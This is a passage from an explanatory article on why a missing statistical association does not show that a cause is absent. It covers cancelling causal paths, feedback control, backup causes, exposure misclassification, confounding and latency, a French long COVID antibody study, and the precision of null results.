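The ratio is exactly 1 only if the pregnancy rate is exactly 50%. Evans reports that defenders of faithfulness usually answer this example by arguing that such a balance is unstable and that a change in background conditions would expose the cause. A critic who suspects that two routes are cancelling can therefore look at a population where one route is weaker, such as women whose partners have had vasectomies.

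All the ratios in the table are correct. A woman choosing between the pill and no contraception may want the ratio for women like her, taking into account the pregnancies she might have without the pill. A woman who takes the pill for acne and already uses another reliable contraceptive wants the ratio of 2. When a leaflet lists thrombosis as a side effect, the claim is closer to what the second woman wants to know, so a ratio of 1 among all women does not refute it.

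A researcher can try to estimate the direct effect by comparing only women who are not pregnant. In the invented figures, their risk is 20 per 100,000 on the pill and 10 off it, which is the correct ratio of 2. But the comparison is valid only if nothing else affects both pregnancy and thrombosis. Suppose a quarter of all women have a hidden condition that makes them infertile and adds 40 per 100,000 to their risk, while half the women off the pill become pregnant as before. Among non-pregnant women off the pill, half then have the condition and a risk of 50, and the other half have a risk of 10, for an average of 30. Among women on the pill, a quarter have a risk of 60 and the rest have a risk of 20, so the average is also 30.

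The ratio is therefore 1 among non-pregnant women, and also among all women, since pregnant women have a risk of 30 too. Yet the pill directly adds 10 per 100,000 to every woman's risk. The comparison doesn't show this effect because women who stay off the pill and don't become pregnant are unusually likely to have the condition, whereas women on the pill are not.

### The same cancellation in a linear model

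The algebra is simpler when the variables are quantities. Let $X$ be the cause, $M$ the intermediate variable (pregnancy, in the example) and $Y$ the outcome:

$$M = bX + e_M, \qquad Y = aX + cM + e_Y.$$

Here $a$ is the direct effect, $b$ and $c$ are the two steps of the indirect route, and $e_M$ and $e_Y$ are independent influences from outside. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

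$$Y = (a + bc)X + c\,e_M + e_Y.$$

The correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is zero when the direct effect $a$ and the indirect effect $bc$ sum to zero. For example, if $a = 0.3$, $b = -0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, the indirect effect is $-0.3$, which cancels the direct effect.

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) uses this model to show when faithfulness matters. If researchers already know that $X$ comes before $M$ and $M$ before $Y$, they can estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ one by one, and the cancellation doesn't mislead them. A regression of $Y$ on both $X$ and $M$ recovers $a$ if the outside influences are independent. In the pill example they aren't, because of the hidden condition. Researchers need to assume faithfulness when they don't know the order of the variables, or when they have only the overall association.

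### How often effects nearly cancel

Critics of faithfulness asked how anyone could be confident that a real population satisfies it. The standard answer is a theorem about drawing the strengths of the arrows in any loop-free graph at random from a smooth distribution, meaning one that does not pile up probability on special values. The theorem states that the chance of drawing an unfaithful system is zero. Meek (2013) proved it for variables with a finite number of values in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which first appeared in 1995, and credited the corresponding result for normally distributed variables to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

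The proof works because an accidental independence occurs only when the strengths satisfy a polynomial equation, such as $a + bc = 0$ in the linear model. For any given $b$ and $c$, only one value of $a$ satisfies this equation, and the chance of drawing exactly that value from a continuous distribution is zero. A finite graph has only finitely many such equations, so the chance of satisfying any of them is still zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* extends the idea beyond particular families of distributions and also concludes that faithful systems are typical.

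The theorem is correct, but it gives little assurance when the sample is finite, because only an enormous study can distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.001. Meek saw this himself and suggested that the interesting questions about learning from data concern near violations of faithfulness.

In the pill example, if 30% of women not taking it become pregnant, the true ratio is 1.25, or 20 cases per 100,000 compared with 16. A trial would need about 1.8 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

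Uhler and colleagues measured how common near-cancellation is in simulated systems. They generated random graphs and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. They then looked for correlations that were close to zero even though the graph did not force them to be zero. These included partial correlations, which measure the association between two variables after adjusting for others. In graphs with 10 variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly all the systems had at least one such correlation within 0.1 of zero. About 90% had one within 0.01, and about 70% had one within 0.001. A study needs roughly 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, but 78,000 for 0.01 and 7.8 million for 0.001.

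These percentages are alarming for a program that tries to reconstruct a whole graph, because one false independence can cause it to draw the wrong graph, but they are much less alarming for someone testing one label. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and researchers can adjust each pair for any of 256 combinations of the other eight variables. That makes up to 11,520 correlations, so it is not surprising that at least one is tiny.

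The three-variable model gives a better idea of how often this happens with a single cause and outcome. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $X$, $e_M$ and $e_Y$ all have the same variance, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 11.5% of the time. In many of those cases, the direct effect is also small. But in about 5% of all draws, the correlation is that weak even though the direct effect is at least 0.25 in size. So in this model, a substantial direct effect sometimes leaves a negligible correlation, but usually doesn't.

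Any such figure depends on how the simulation generates its causes. Uhler and colleagues point out that drawing more strengths near zero would produce more near-cancellations, and drawing more near the extremes would produce fewer. They also tried excluding weak arrows, which helped a lot in trees, where only one route connects any two variables. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel routes, because strong effects can cancel there too.

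No sample size is large enough for every case. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, examined methods that infer causes without knowing the order of events or whether there are hidden common causes. For any one faithful system, some of these methods will eventually reach the right answer as the data accumulate. But faithful systems can be arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, so no method can guarantee in advance how much data will be enough. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* avoids this problem by making a different assumption. The tradeoff is an answer of "undecidable" in some cases, as Uhler and colleagues note, but that would be a fair answer for many null results.

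### Control systems

The theorem about random strengths doesn't apply when something has adjusted the strengths so that effects cancel. A thermostat, for example, continually adjusts the heating to keep a room at the chosen temperature. In a well-regulated house, outdoor temperature may therefore have almost no association with indoor temperature, even though cold weather still cools the house and the rooms would get colder if the boiler broke.

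Kennaway argues that such systems violate faithfulness as a matter of course. His simplest model has a controlled variable $P$ (the room temperature), a target $R$, an output $O$ (the heating) and a disturbance $D$ (the weather):

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D.$$

The output rises whenever the controlled variable is below the target and falls whenever it is above, at a speed set by $k$. Kennaway kept the target at zero, let the disturbance vary slowly and randomly, and simulated 1,000 seconds. He found these correlations:

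| Variables | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Direct | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | Only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero because of how the signals varied. The variables with direct causal connections therefore had no detectable correlation, while the two with no direct connection were almost perfectly correlated. Someone relying on the correlations would conclude that the weather affects the heating but not the room.

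A short derivation explains the result for the output and the controlled variable. With the target at zero, the first equation becomes $dO/dt = -kP$, so $P$ is proportional to the rate of change of $O$. Consider a period of length $T$ in which the output ends at the level where it started. Its average rate of change is zero, so its covariance with its own rate of change is just the average of their product:

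$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt = \frac{O(T)^2 - O(0)^2}{2T} = 0.$$

The correlation between $O$ and $P$ is therefore zero too. If the output does not quite return to its starting level, the fraction still shrinks towards zero over a long period, as long as the output stays within bounds. This holds whatever the value of $k$, so it does not depend on a fragile balance like the one in the pill example.

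Two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, an electrical component in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage follows a regular wave, its correlation with the current is zero, but a plot of one against the other traces an ellipse, which reveals the connection. If the voltage varies irregularly and the measurements are far apart, the plot is a shapeless cloud. Measuring more often would reveal the connection, but collecting more measurements at the same intervals would not.

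Adjusting for the disturbance is also difficult. In the simple model, $O + D$ equals $P$ exactly, so the correlation between the two is 1. Kennaway then supposed that researchers could not measure a part of the disturbance that accounted for a tenth of its variance. The correlation between $P$ and the sum of the output and the measured disturbance fell to 0.13, because the controller kept $P$ so steady that the unmeasured part varied far more than $P$ did.

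Meek's theorem covers only graphs without loops, so Kennaway's examples don't contradict it. In a control system, the output and the controlled variable affect each other. He argues that such loops are common in living things and societies. For instance, people keep a nearly constant deep body temperature, so finding the same temperature in volunteers in a cool room and a warm one would not show that room temperature has no effect on the body. He admits that his work is theoretical and that nobody yet knew how much these effects distort the analysis of real data.

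A defender of a label could abuse this argument by imagining a hidden controller behind every null result. To guard against this, Kennaway describes a test in which the researcher applies a disturbance that should change a variable and checks whether the variable stays steady. If it does, something else should have changed to oppose the disturbance, as shivering counteracts the cold. A defender who can't find such a change has no evidence for a controller.

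### Backup causes

A cause can also leave no association because something else produces the same effect when the cause is absent. Suppose a hospital has a generator that starts whenever the mains supply fails. The lights are on whether or not the mains supply is working, so the two have no association, even though the mains supply powers the lights on most days of the year. If the generator starts in only 95% of power cuts, a small association appears, because the lights are on 100% of the time with mains power and 95% without it.

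Such examples have long been a problem for philosophers who define a cause as something that makes its effect more probable. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* describes causes that don't raise the probability of their effects as one of the two main sources of counterexamples to the simple version of that theory. In another example, a bullet kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell would have killed him.

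Backup causes are easy to overlook in medicine when the comparison group receives a different treatment. If 80% of patients recover on an old drug and 80% recover on a new one, the risk ratio for recovery is 1, but both drugs may work. Similarly, a trial of the muscle-pain drug against a sister drug that causes just as much pain would show no difference, but both leaflets could be right to list muscle pain as a side effect. Adding a placebo group would show whether the drugs cause the pain.

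When a backup masks the effect of removing a cause, the general remedy is to remove both together. If the lights go out only when both the mains and the generator are off, each is a cause of the light. Biologists and engineers can often do this, but only if they know what the backup is. The same problem arises in neural networks, where other components sometimes compensate for one that researchers have switched off.

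### Causes that act only in combination

Many staircases have a light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either switch always changes the light. But if the top switch is up half the time, at random, the light is on half the time whichever way the bottom switch points. The position of the bottom switch then has no association with whether the light is on, even though it is one of the causes.

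Logicians call this relation exclusive-or because the light is on when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the top switch is up a share $\pi$ of the time, the light is on with probability $\pi$ for one position of the bottom switch and $1 - \pi$ for the other. These probabilities differ by $|1 - 2\pi|$, so the association disappears only when $\pi$ is one half. Recording both switches makes the association reappear, because whenever the top switch is up, the position of the bottom switch determines whether the light is on.

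*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (Brulé, 2017) gives a model in which a randomized trial finds no association despite a real cause. In medical terms, suppose there are two drugs and two equally common types of patient. Patients who take the wrong drug for their type fall ill. In ordinary practice, every patient takes the right drug, so nobody falls ill and both drugs look harmless. A trial that assigns the drugs at random would give half the patients in each group the wrong one. Half of each group would fall ill and the risk ratio would be 1, even though the choice of drug determined the outcome for every patient.

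The trial would still contain a strong clue, because the illness affects 50% of patients in both groups and nobody outside the trial. Doctors would surely notice this, but a researcher who reported only the comparison between the two groups would miss it.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) gives an example in which adjusting for a known cause removes the only visible association. $X_1$ affects both $X_2$ and $X_3$, and $X_2$ also affects $X_3$ directly, through an unobserved fair coin toss. The result of the toss is added to $X_3$ unchanged if $X_2$ is positive and reversed if $X_2$ is negative. Since a reversed fair coin is still a fair coin, $X_2$ has no association with $X_3$ among cases with the same $X_1$.

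Without the adjustment, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are correlated, because $X_1$ affects both. Reversing the sign of $X_2$ would change $X_3$ in every case, so $X_2$ is a cause of $X_3$. But a careful researcher would adjust for $X_1$, see the association vanish and conclude that $X_2$ is not a cause. This mistake would have few practical consequences unless someone could observe the coin toss, because changing $X_2$ for a whole population would leave the same proportion of cases at each value of $X_3$.

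### What experiments repair

Randomisation removes the influences on a cause, such as the effects of age, income and health on the decision to take a drug. Brulé gives the example of a drug whose unpleasant side effects put off the patients it would help most. A survey of people who chose to take it could miss the benefit, but an ideal randomised trial would not.

Even when a cause is randomized, its effects can cancel each other out. Suppose researchers randomly assign women to the pill or to no contraception. Half the women in the second group become pregnant, which raises their risk of thrombosis. Both groups have a thrombosis risk of 20 per 100,000, so the risk ratio is 1. The trial has correctly measured the pill's total effect in that population, which is zero, but it has not shown that the pill is harmless to the blood vessels.

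Comparing only the non-pregnant women in this trial could also mislead. Randomisation decides who takes the pill but not who becomes pregnant, so the hidden condition from the earlier example would again distort the result. A better trial would give every woman a reliable non-hormonal contraceptive and then randomly add the pill or a placebo. Hardly anyone in either group would become pregnant, so the pill would have almost no effect through pregnancy, and its direct effect would appear as a ratio close to 2.

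Researchers can detect backup causes and causes that act in combination by randomising two things at once. Suppose they assign each patient to drug A, drug B, both or neither. If either drug alone is enough to cause muscle pain, pain will be equally common in the first three groups and rarer in the fourth. If each drug causes pain alone but the two cancel each other out when taken together, pain will be common in the first two groups and rare in the other two. In this second case, a trial that randomised only drug A would find no association between drug A and pain if half the patients happened to be taking drug B.

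Experiments on control systems have a different difficulty, because the controller offsets a mild intervention as it would any other disturbance. Kennaway describes a candle placed near a room thermostat. The heating turns down, so the thermostat stays at its set temperature while the rest of the room gets colder. An experimenter can overwhelm the controller with a stronger intervention, but then the system is no longer working normally, and the results may not explain how it usually behaves.

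When an experiment is impossible, researchers must rely on a causal model, and a null result is only as reliable as that model. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) examines whether smoking affects blood glucose, using records of 3,477 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The paper considers three ways to estimate the average effect, each with its own assumptions about what causes what. The simplest adjusts for age, sex, weight and medical history. It could fail if health-conscious people both smoke less and eat better, because the study did not measure health consciousness. The paper warns that a test based on a model with false assumptions may provide no information about whether the effect is zero.

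The method multiplies the three estimates together. If smoking has no average effect and at least one model is right, the true value of the product is zero, so a product clearly different from zero is evidence of an effect. But a single wrong model whose estimate happens to be zero makes the whole product zero, however large the real effect is, so a null result can't show that there is no effect.

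## How measurement and study design hide an association

The causes in the previous section left no association in the population, so even a flawless survey would have found none. In other cases the association exists, but researchers miss it because of how they choose whom to study, sort people into classes or decide when to stop. Researchers can often calculate whether such a fault is large enough to explain a null result.

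### Misclassification

Researchers who ask people about an exposure, or test their blood for it, will misclassify some of them. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* defines sensitivity as the proportion of exposed people classified as exposed, and specificity as the proportion of unexposed people classified as unexposed. Misclassification is nondifferential if these proportions are the same for people with and without the disease.

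If 10,000 people in a population of 100,000 have an exposure that raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 3%, there are 300 cases among the exposed and 900 among everyone else. If researchers measure the exposure with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, they correctly classify 6,000 exposed people, including 180 cases, but they also misclassify 9,000 unexposed people as exposed, including 90 cases. The group they call exposed then has 270 cases among 15,000 people, a risk of 1.8%. The group they call unexposed has 930 cases among 85,000 people, a risk of 1.09%. The measured risk ratio is about 1.65, while the true ratio is 3.

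| Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk in "exposed" group | Risk in "unexposed" group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.00% | 1.00% | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.00% | 1.09% | 2.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.05% | 1.00% | 2.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.80% | 1.09% | 1.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.29% | 1.14% | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.20% | 1.20% | 1.00 |

The association vanishes when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.4, researchers classify 60% of the exposed people as exposed, but also 60% of the unexposed, so the classification is unrelated to true exposure. If the sum is below 1, the association reverses.

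When an exposure is rare, low specificity weakens an association more than low sensitivity does. A specificity of 0.9 would misclassify 9,000 of the 90,000 unexposed people as exposed, almost as many as are truly exposed. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* calls that specificity, along with a sensitivity of 0.5, realistic in many areas of epidemiology. In this population, those values would make a true ratio of 3 appear as 1.54.

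In general, let $p$ be the share of people who are exposed, $s$ the sensitivity, $t$ the specificity, and $P = sp + (1-t)(1-p)$ the share whom researchers classify as exposed. If the true risks are $R_1$ and $R_0$, then

$$\text{observed risk difference} = (R_1 - R_0)\,\frac{p(1-p)(s+t-1)}{P(1-P)}.$$

When a defender of a label blames poor measurement, a critic can use the same arithmetic in reverse. Suppose 10% of people are exposed, and exposure is measured with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. If the upper limit of the study's interval for the risk ratio is 1.12, the highest true ratio compatible with that limit is about 1.35, so measurement this poor would still not reconcile the result with a label that implies a ratio of 1.5.

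The effect of errors in recording the outcome depends on the kind of error. If doctors miss 40% of cases in both groups, risks of 3% and 1% become 1.8% and 0.6%, and the ratio is still 3. If they instead catch every case but wrongly diagnose 1% of healthy people, they add almost a percentage point to each group's risk. The risks become 3.97% and 1.99%, and the ratio falls to about 2. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found the same pattern in simulations. Missing the same share of cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated people caused almost no bias, but lowering the specificity from 1 to 0.99 always made the vaccine look noticeably less effective.

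### When the bias goes the other way

Epidemiologists have a rule of thumb that nondifferential errors bias results towards the null. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* repeats this rule but allows for exceptions, some of which are common.

The rule can fail when there are more than two exposure classes. Suppose three groups of 10,000 people have low, medium and high exposure, and only high exposure is harmful, raising the risk from 1% to 3%. If researchers record 40% of the highly exposed people as medium, the recorded medium group has 220 cases among 14,000 people. Its risk is 1.57 times that of the low group, although the true ratio is 1.

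*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* notes that errors in measuring the exposure must also be independent of errors in measuring the outcome. If some people tick "yes" to everything on a questionnaire, they over-report both, which creates an association.

Comparisons between whole towns or countries are another exception. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that misclassifying individuals changes a group's recorded average exposure but not its average risk. If 20% of one town and 60% of another are exposed, a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 would give recorded figures of 20% and 40%. The recorded difference in exposure is half the true difference, while the difference in disease is unchanged, so the exposure looks twice as harmful as it is. This kind of error therefore can't explain a null result from such a study.

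Finally, the rule describes an average over many studies, and chance can outweigh the bias in any one of them. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, makes this point against researchers who argued that their exposure errors had probably weakened an association. It cites a simulation in which overestimates became more likely as the true risk ratio fell. So someone defending a causal label can't assume that the true association is stronger than the observed one.

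However, a defender of the label can predict that if measurement error is hiding an effect, better measurement should make the association stronger. Phillips and Goodman give the example of an association that is stronger for cancers confirmed under a microscope than for a looser definition of the disease. They say this kind of inconsistency should make researchers more comfortable with a causal conclusion.

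Researchers who can't get better measurements can recalculate their results under a range of assumed error rates. *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children* found no clear association between exposure to cats and worse asthma. It then recalculated the results assuming that the study had identified only 20–40%, 40–60% or 50–70% of the exposed children. The corrected odds ratios for asthma attacks were 0.89 or 0.90, and the widest intervals ran from 0.56 to 1.15. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For uncommon events, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio.) Nondifferential misclassification on that scale was therefore not hiding a large harm.

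### Too little variation

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, every kind of study of individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Because everyone smoked the same amount, researchers would see only differences in susceptibility, even though smoking caused most of the cases.

England was close to Rose's imaginary country, where everyone smokes, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their first study of smoking in 1950. Of 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other diseases. The comparison between smokers and non-smokers depended on 29 of the 1,298 men. If those 29 had smoked too, Doll and Hill could only have compared heavy smokers with light smokers.

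When everyone is exposed, the risk ratio is unknown rather than 1, because there is no unexposed group to compare with. When the exposure varies only a little, the correlation is usually weak. Suppose exposure and outcome have a correlation of 0.5 in the general population, and researchers study a group in which the standard deviation of the exposure is half as large. If each unit of exposure has the same effect and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.28. The outcome can also vary too little, as when an AI model never misbehaves in a test meant to show which internal signals are associated with misbehaviour.

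Rose's remedy was to compare populations with different exposures. This brings back the variation, but populations also differ in many other ways.

### Mixed classes

A class can contain both harmful and harmless versions of an exposure. Snow's cholera figures, which Hill used, are an example. During the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow counted 1,263 deaths in the 40,046 houses that the Southwark and Vauxhall company supplied with polluted water, and 98 deaths in the 26,107 houses that the Lambeth company supplied with cleaner water. In the rest of London there were 1,422 deaths in 256,423 houses.

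The death rate among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers was 5.7 times that in the rest of London. If Snow had put both companies' customers into one class, the ratio would have been 3.7. If only one in 15 houses in that class had bought Southwark and Vauxhall's polluted water, with the same death rates for each company, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1. "Water from these two companies" would then have looked harmless, even with accurate records of every house and death.

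Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán showed in 2013 that when a treatment has several versions, a study with suitable adjustment for confounding estimates the effect of the mixture of versions its participants received. A null result for that mixture doesn't show that each version has no effect, or that a different mixture would have no effect in another population. It does count against labeling the whole class harmful.

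An outcome class can be too broad, too. *The Context of COVID-19 at 18 Months in Relation to Depression, Anxiety* reports a survey of 25 persistent symptoms, including tiredness, poor sleep and headaches. At least one symptom affected 90.5% of people who said they had had COVID-19 and 78.0% of those who said they had not. The ratio is only 1.16, but with a baseline of 78.0% it could not have exceeded 1.28. A severe or unusual symptom would have left more room for a difference.

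### Confounding, selection and short follow-up

A third factor can mask a harm if it makes the exposed group healthier. In 1996, Appleton, French and Vanderpump reported 20 years of follow-up on 1,314 women in Whickham, in north-east England. Smoking looked protective, because 24% of the smokers had died, compared with 31% of the women who had never smoked. Age hid the harm, since few of the oldest women were smokers and most of the oldest women died whether they smoked or not. Among women who were 55 to 64 at the start, 44% of the smokers had died, compared with 33% of the others.

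Selection can produce a similar distortion. Employers tend to hire people who are fit enough to work, so comparing workers with the general population makes a job look safer than it is. Fox and Collier (1976) studied men who made vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics. In the first five years after they joined the industry, their death rate was as low as 37% of the rate expected from national figures. The advantage had almost disappeared after 15 years. If a group of workers would normally die at 70% of the national rate, a hazard that raises their death rate by 43% brings them up to the national average, so the hazard appears to have no effect. Comparing exposed workers with other workers removes much of this healthy worker effect, but some may remain because the healthiest workers may stay longest in the most exposed jobs.

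A study can also end before the effect appears. In an American trial, 39,876 women took low-dose aspirin every other day or a placebo. After ten years, the risk ratio for bowel cancer was 0.97 (interval 0.77 to 1.24). Nancy Cook and colleagues reported in 2013 that over 18 years the rate of bowel cancer was 20% lower in the aspirin group (interval 3% to 33%). Almost all of the difference appeared after the tenth year. This delay is plausible because bowel cancers develop slowly, although by then the women had stopped taking the trial's pills and could choose whether to take aspirin.

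Even a study that runs longer than the delay may dilute the effect. If an exposure triples a constant background risk, but only after ten years, a 12-year study will find a risk ratio of about 1.33. Anyone who defends a causal label by citing latency should therefore say how long the delay is and predict what will happen when it ends.

### Long COVID and antibody tests

Misclassification was central to a dispute about long COVID, in which symptoms persist after COVID-19. In November 2021, Joane Matta and colleagues published an analysis of 26,823 volunteers from CONSTANCES, a French cohort study. Between May and November 2020, the volunteers sent in dried blood spots for an antibody test. In December and January, they reported in a questionnaire whether they believed they had had COVID-19 and whether they had symptoms that had lasted at least eight weeks. The researchers excluded people who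 reported a first infection after their blood test.

| | Believed they had had COVID-19 | Did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive antibody test | 453 | 638 |
| Negative antibody test | 461 | 25,271 |

Matta and colleagues put participants' belief that they had had COVID-19 and their test result into the same statistical model for each symptom. Belief was associated with almost every symptom, with odds ratios from 1.39 to 16.37. A positive test was associated only with loss of smell (odds ratio 2.72, interval 1.66 to 4.46). The researchers suggested that persistent symptoms may have led people to believe they had had COVID-19, or that the belief may have made symptoms more likely. Some people on social media claimed the study showed that long COVID did not exist. Science Feedback's *Claim that French study showed long COVID doesn't exist misinterprets study* replied that the researchers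 had not concluded this and that their design could not have supported it.

Critics concentrated on the antibody test, for which the paper gave a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97.5%. Few of the volunteers had been infected, so even with a test this accurate, a large share of the positive results could be false. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, calculated from the 1,091 positive results that only 1.86% of the volunteers had been infected, which would make 658 of the positives, or 60%, false. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at the association of self-reported COVID-19 infection*, the statistician Kevin McConway estimated that about four in ten were false, using the paper's assumption that 4% of the volunteers had been infected. That infection rate would have produced nearly 1,600 positive tests, far more than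 the actual 1,091.

The 60% estimate is sensitive to small changes in the test's specificity. If the specificity was 99%, only about a quarter of the positives were false. But a second laboratory test gives some independent support for a high figure. *Long-lasting Symptoms After an Acute COVID-19 Infection*, which used the same survey programme, describes this test, which looks for antibodies that can block the virus. PubPeer commenters cite another paper from the programme in which only 38% of the positive samples passed this stricter test. The other 62% weren't necessarily false positives, because some people who failed the second test may still have been infected.

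The test also missed infections. Antibody levels fall over time, and commenters on PubPeer cited a study in which 26% of people who had tested positive with the same commercial test were negative at follow-up. Matta and colleagues had estimated that there were 139 missed infections, less than 1% of the negative results, and thought this too few to matter. But most of those people probably knew or suspected that they had been ill. If all 139 were among the 461 people who believed they had had COVID-19 despite a negative test, they made up 30% of that group.

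Misclassification alone did not remove the associations. When the researchers left belief out of the model, a positive test was associated with ten categories of symptoms, with an odds ratio of 15.69 for loss of smell. The associations other than loss of smell disappeared only when the researchers added belief. This would make sense if belief was a better record of infection than the antibody test. About two-thirds of the believers said that a doctor or another test had confirmed their infection. They had received their antibody results before they answered the questionnaire, so their answers could combine those results with everything else they knew.

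Suppose, as an invented example, that 2.5% of uninfected people have trouble concentrating and that infection triples the figure to 7.5%. If 60% of positive tests are false, 4.5% of people with positive tests have the symptom, and the risk ratio is about 1.8. If everyone who believes they were infected is right, the antibody result is unrelated to the symptom among them. Among the 638 people who have a positive test but don't believe they were infected, suppose nine in ten results are false. About 19 of them would be expected to have the symptom, compared with 16 if none had been infected. Researchers who separated people by belief would therefore find almost no association between the test result and the symptom, even though infection tripled the risk.

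A PubPeer commenter inferred from figures in a reply by the corresponding author, Lemogne, that about 92% of the positive samples from non-believers failed the stricter test, so roughly that share may have been false positives. The commenter then corrected the symptom rates for false positives. When the false positives were spread evenly between believers and non-believers, nine symptoms besides loss of smell were associated with a positive test. When they made up 92% of the positives among non-believers, fatigue and poor concentration were still associated with a positive test. These corrections depend on the assumed error rates, but they show that the null results were fragile.

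According to his critics on PubPeer, Lemogne continued to defend the conclusion by assuming that 4% of the volunteers had been infected. In May 2022, the journal published criticisms of the study by Re'em, Symeonides and McCorkell (2022) and by Tack (2022), in separate letters both titled *Serology Test Results and Other Important Characteristics of Patients*, and the researchers replied. The journal also corrected the article, adding the lack of information on false positives and false negatives as a limitation and removing the estimate of how many people had been infected.

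The critics were right about the test, but some of them relied too much on people's belief that they had had COVID-19 as evidence of infection. Someone with months of unexplained fatigue has a reason to conclude that an earlier cough was COVID-19, whereas someone who recovered quickly may never think about it again. Classifying people by belief therefore produces different errors depending on their symptoms, which can exaggerate an association. The critics' evidence from loss of smell has the same problem. Among people with positive tests, 9.7% of believers and 1.1% of non-believers had this symptom. More of the believers may have been infected, but people who lost their sense of smell in 2020 also had a very good reason to believe they had COVID-19.

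Another critic, the virologist Jeremy Rossman, himself relied on a missing association. He told the Science Media Centre that most symptoms were no more common among believers with a confirmed infection than among believers without one. He argued that if belief caused the symptoms, confirmation should have strengthened the belief and made the symptoms more common. But if infection caused the symptoms, they should also have been more common in the confirmed group, unless almost all the unconfirmed believers had been infected too. So this null result doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

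The study supports the conclusion that, once researchers know whether someone believes they have had COVID-19, this antibody test adds little to their ability to predict most lasting symptoms. This finding about the test doesn't refute the claim that infection causes those symptoms. McConway accepted a more modest conclusion, that some people with symptoms attributed to long COVID may never have had the virus, and he thought it reasonable for doctors to consider other causes. In the same set of reactions, the physician David Strain said that other viruses can also cause long-lasting symptoms.

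Later studies measured infection better. *Divergent adaptive immune responses define two types of Long COVID*, a 2023 paper quoted in the forum thread *Association of Self-reported COVID-19 Infection and SARS-CoV-2 Serology Test Results*, used more sensitive tests on long COVID patients whose standard antibody test was negative. Half of them had immune signs of a past infection. In *Assessing the association between antibody status and symptoms of long COVID*, people with a laboratory-confirmed infection had similar symptoms whether or not they had antibodies. But those with both a confirmed infection and antibodies had more fatigue and worse physical health than uninfected controls. If antibodies don't predict symptoms among infected people, we would expect them not to predict symptoms among the French believers either, provided most of those believers had been infected.

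*Persistent Symptoms in SARS‐CoV‐2‐Infected and Non‐Infected Household Members* provides the most direct comparison. This Dutch study tested 297 people's saliva ten times over six weeks, which made infections much harder to miss. Six months later, 15.2% of infected adults had lung symptoms, compared with 3.4% of uninfected adults. For fatigue, the difference between 12.8% and 3.4% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). The study is small, and if participants knew their test results, their beliefs could still have influenced their answers. Even so, by testing repeatedly for the virus, researchers found an association between infection and breathing problems that the French antibody results did not show.

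## How precise a null result must be

Even with perfect measurements, a study can miss an association if its sample is too small. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. "Not significant" therefore means only that the observed difference would not be very surprising if there were no effect.

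Suppose the leaflet for the muscle-pain drug implies at least 2 extra cases of pain per 100 patients. Against a background of 10 in 100, that is a risk ratio of 1.2. Four invented trials, including the two described earlier, test the claim:

| Patients per group | Cases of pain, drug and placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Significant? | Excludes a ratio of 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 and 10 | 1.00 (0.44 to 2.30) | No | No |
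| 900 | 115 and 90 | 1.28 (0.99 to 1.66) | No | No |
| 5,000 | 500 and 500 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5,250 and 5,000 | 1.05 (1.01 to 1.09) | Yes | Yes |

The trials with 100 and 900 patients per group found no significant effect, but they don't contradict the leaflet. The trial with 5,000 per group and the largest trial both do. The largest trial found a significant effect, but that effect was half an extra case per 100 patients, which is less than the leaflet implies.

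None of the four trials shows that the drug has no effect at all. An interval always has some width, so a study can exclude effects above a certain size but not every effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reminds biologists that an ordinary p-value can only count against the hypothesis of no effect, never in favour of it.

### How common the confusion is

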